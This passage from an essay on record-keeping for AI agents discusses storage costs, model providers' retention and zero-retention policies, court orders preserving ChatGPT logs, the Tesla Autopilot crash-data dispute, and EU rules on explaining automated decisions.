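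For most agents, encryption with a separate key per customer is the best of the four, because the shop can read the full text while a dispute is likely and destroy the key later. The shop should also leave unencrypted a few fields that mean little by themselves, such as the software versions, the amount and the number of orders that fitted the complaint. After the key is destroyed, "orders that fit: 2" would still show that the agent should have asked which order the customer meant.

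### What storage costs

Cost is a poor reason for keeping less. Suppose an agent makes 40 model calls to reach a decision, and its input grows steadily to 60,000 tokens, so that the average call has 30,000. At 4 bytes per token, saving the full input of every call takes

40 × 30,000 × 4 = 4,800,000 bytes, or 4.8 MB.

Most of this is repetition, because each input contains the previous one. Saving only the new text takes

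60,000 × 4 = 240,000 bytes, or 0.24 MB,

which is a twentieth as much. In general, with n calls and steady growth, the saving is a factor of about n/2, so it matters most for long tasks. The scaffold should store a hash of each full input as well, so that an investigator can check that the pieces go back together correctly. If the scaffold replaces old text with a summary, the summary counts as new text.

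A company that makes 10,000 such decisions a day would accumulate about 17.5 terabytes a year if it stored full copies, or 0.9 if it stored only new text. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte a month, storing a year's records would cost $350 a month for full copies or $18 for new text only. Storing hashes instead of text would save little more. Sharif estimates up to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, so one record for each of the 40 calls would take up to 0.08 MB, a third of what the new text needs.

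### How long the providers keep text

The model's provider often keeps a copy of these records, but only for a few weeks and mainly to detect misuse, so a shop can't rely on it as a long-term record. OpenAI keeps its misuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days for the company's API, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. Each company also offers some customers "zero data retention", an agreement not to store their text after answering, with exceptions listed in OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*.

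| Provider | Default | Kept longer | Exceptions to zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Stored agents and conversations, until the customer deletes them | Stored agents and conversations; images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Text flagged for misuse, up to 2 years; managed agents' transcripts, until the customer deletes them | Flagged text; managed agents; batches of requests |
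| Google | 55 days | Datasets the customer saves, with no set limit | Requests that use Google Search, 30 days |

The lamp shop's customer complained after nine days, so any of the default copies would still have existed. If the customer had complained on April 10, a 30-day copy would have been deleted five days earlier. A 55-day copy would have been gone by May. None of these defaults would meet the six-month minimum that the AI Act will set for high-risk systems.

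The shop may be unable to read the copy even while it exists. Google allows only its authorised employees to review its monitoring logs, but offers developers a separate log. Google's *Data logging and sharing* says this log lasts 55 days by default, though a project owner can shorten this to 7. A shop that had chosen 7 days to protect its customers' privacy would have lost the record of the March 6 refund on March 13, two days before the complaint. Google switches this log on by default for ordinary model calls only in projects created since October 26, 2026, so an older project may have no log of them.

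Under zero retention, the shop's log may be the only copy of the order list the model received. That is good for the customer's privacy, but it means the model provider can't confirm what the list contained, and only a gateway could. The agreement also doesn't bind anyone else. OpenAI warns that data an agent sends to an outside MCP server falls under that server's retention policy, so the courier company could keep the customer's message for years.

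The rules have also changed quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt hoping that one works. Two months later, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system that looks for such patterns while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert.

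In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic has since announced something similar: monitoring logs that customers can hold in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention with some of the models concerned, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Both designs address a real objection from banks and hospitals, but they leave the text with the company that deployed the agent, which is a problem if that company is under investigation.

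### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. News organisations including *The New York Times* are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how people use it. On May 13, 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

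Judge Wang had refused a similar request at a hearing in January, where she asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who wanted them deleted. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order, and the newspapers had argued that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* notes that the court's preservation order covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs of paying API customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention, since OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. In June, a district judge refused to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users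 delete chats because they are infringing copyright. Many others presumably deleted chats for private reasons, and the order covered their chats too.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The two sides had agreed to this, and the court approved it on October 9. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to preserve the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and that it would keep saving outputs from certain agreed accounts.

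The newspapers then sought the logs themselves. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that they asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works. In January 2026, Judge Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the material protected those interests well enough.

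The newspapers suing OpenAI accuse it of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of redacting the sample until it was "unusable" (The New York Times, *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI denies violating the preservation order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026). At the start of November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

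A person who deleted a chat in May 2025 could not have expected a newspaper's copyright claim to preserve it. The lamp shop can't promise its customers that a lawsuit won't preserve their records too. A court could order the shop to stop destroying keys, and its refund log might then become evidence in an unrelated lawsuit. The shop can reduce this risk by choosing a short retention period before any dispute starts, since a court can't demand text that the shop has already deleted under an ordinary policy.

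### When the suspect holds the log

OpenAI, the defendant, controlled the logs, the search tools and the redaction. A second copy of the records can matter a great deal, as it did after a fatal car crash.

In 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, after its driver bent down to look for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible on August 1, 2025, and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages.

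The Washington Post reported that Tesla had said it couldn't find the key data from the crash. A specialist working for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer, which showed that the car had sent a crash record to Tesla's servers within minutes of the collision. Tesla located its copy after that and denied having hidden it on purpose. Even with the data, the two sides disagreed about who was to blame. The plaintiffs relied on what the car had detected before the impact, while Tesla stressed that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

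The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they had access to the wrecked car. The lamp shop's customer has a bank statement, which shows the $84 but not the order list. If the shop claimed to have no record of the list, a witness's hash could show that the shop had stored one on March 6, but nobody could recover the record from the hash.

European law gives people some access to information about automated decisions that affect them. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment worked. The EU Court of Justice ruled on February 27, 2025 that the company responsible has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Providing a complex formula doesn't meet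 this requirement, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

An agent has no formula to disclose, but the replays described earlier produce this last kind of answer. The shop could say how much the second lamp on the list affected the agent's choice only if it had kept the list. A company that deletes its inputs quickly to protect privacy may therefore be unable to give the explanation that privacy law requires. The duty to explain covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A mistaken refund probably falls outside it, although the €10 contract suggests that the amount of money isn't decisive.

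The company that produced the credit assessment argued that the details were trade secrets. The court required the company to show them to a data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Ezell and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for incidents involving agents. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning traces, so the researchers want companies to give investigators that material on request.

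A company can split each encryption key into three shares, so that any two can rebuild the key and one alone reveals nothing. The company holds one share, an outside auditor the second and a lawyer the third. The company then can't read a customer's record by itself or make it unreadable by destroying its own share. Erasing a record requires two holders to destroy their shares. The company could still delete the encrypted text, so the auditor should keep a copy, which is safe because the auditor can't read it alone.

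This is too elaborate for a lamp shop, where it would be enough to let two named people open the full records and to log each time they do. Anthropic logs every time its reviewers read retained conversations, and the reviewers can't change the log. The shop also needs a rule that stops automatic deletion as soon as someone complains. Without one, the investigator who opened the case on March 15 could lose the order list halfway through the investigation.
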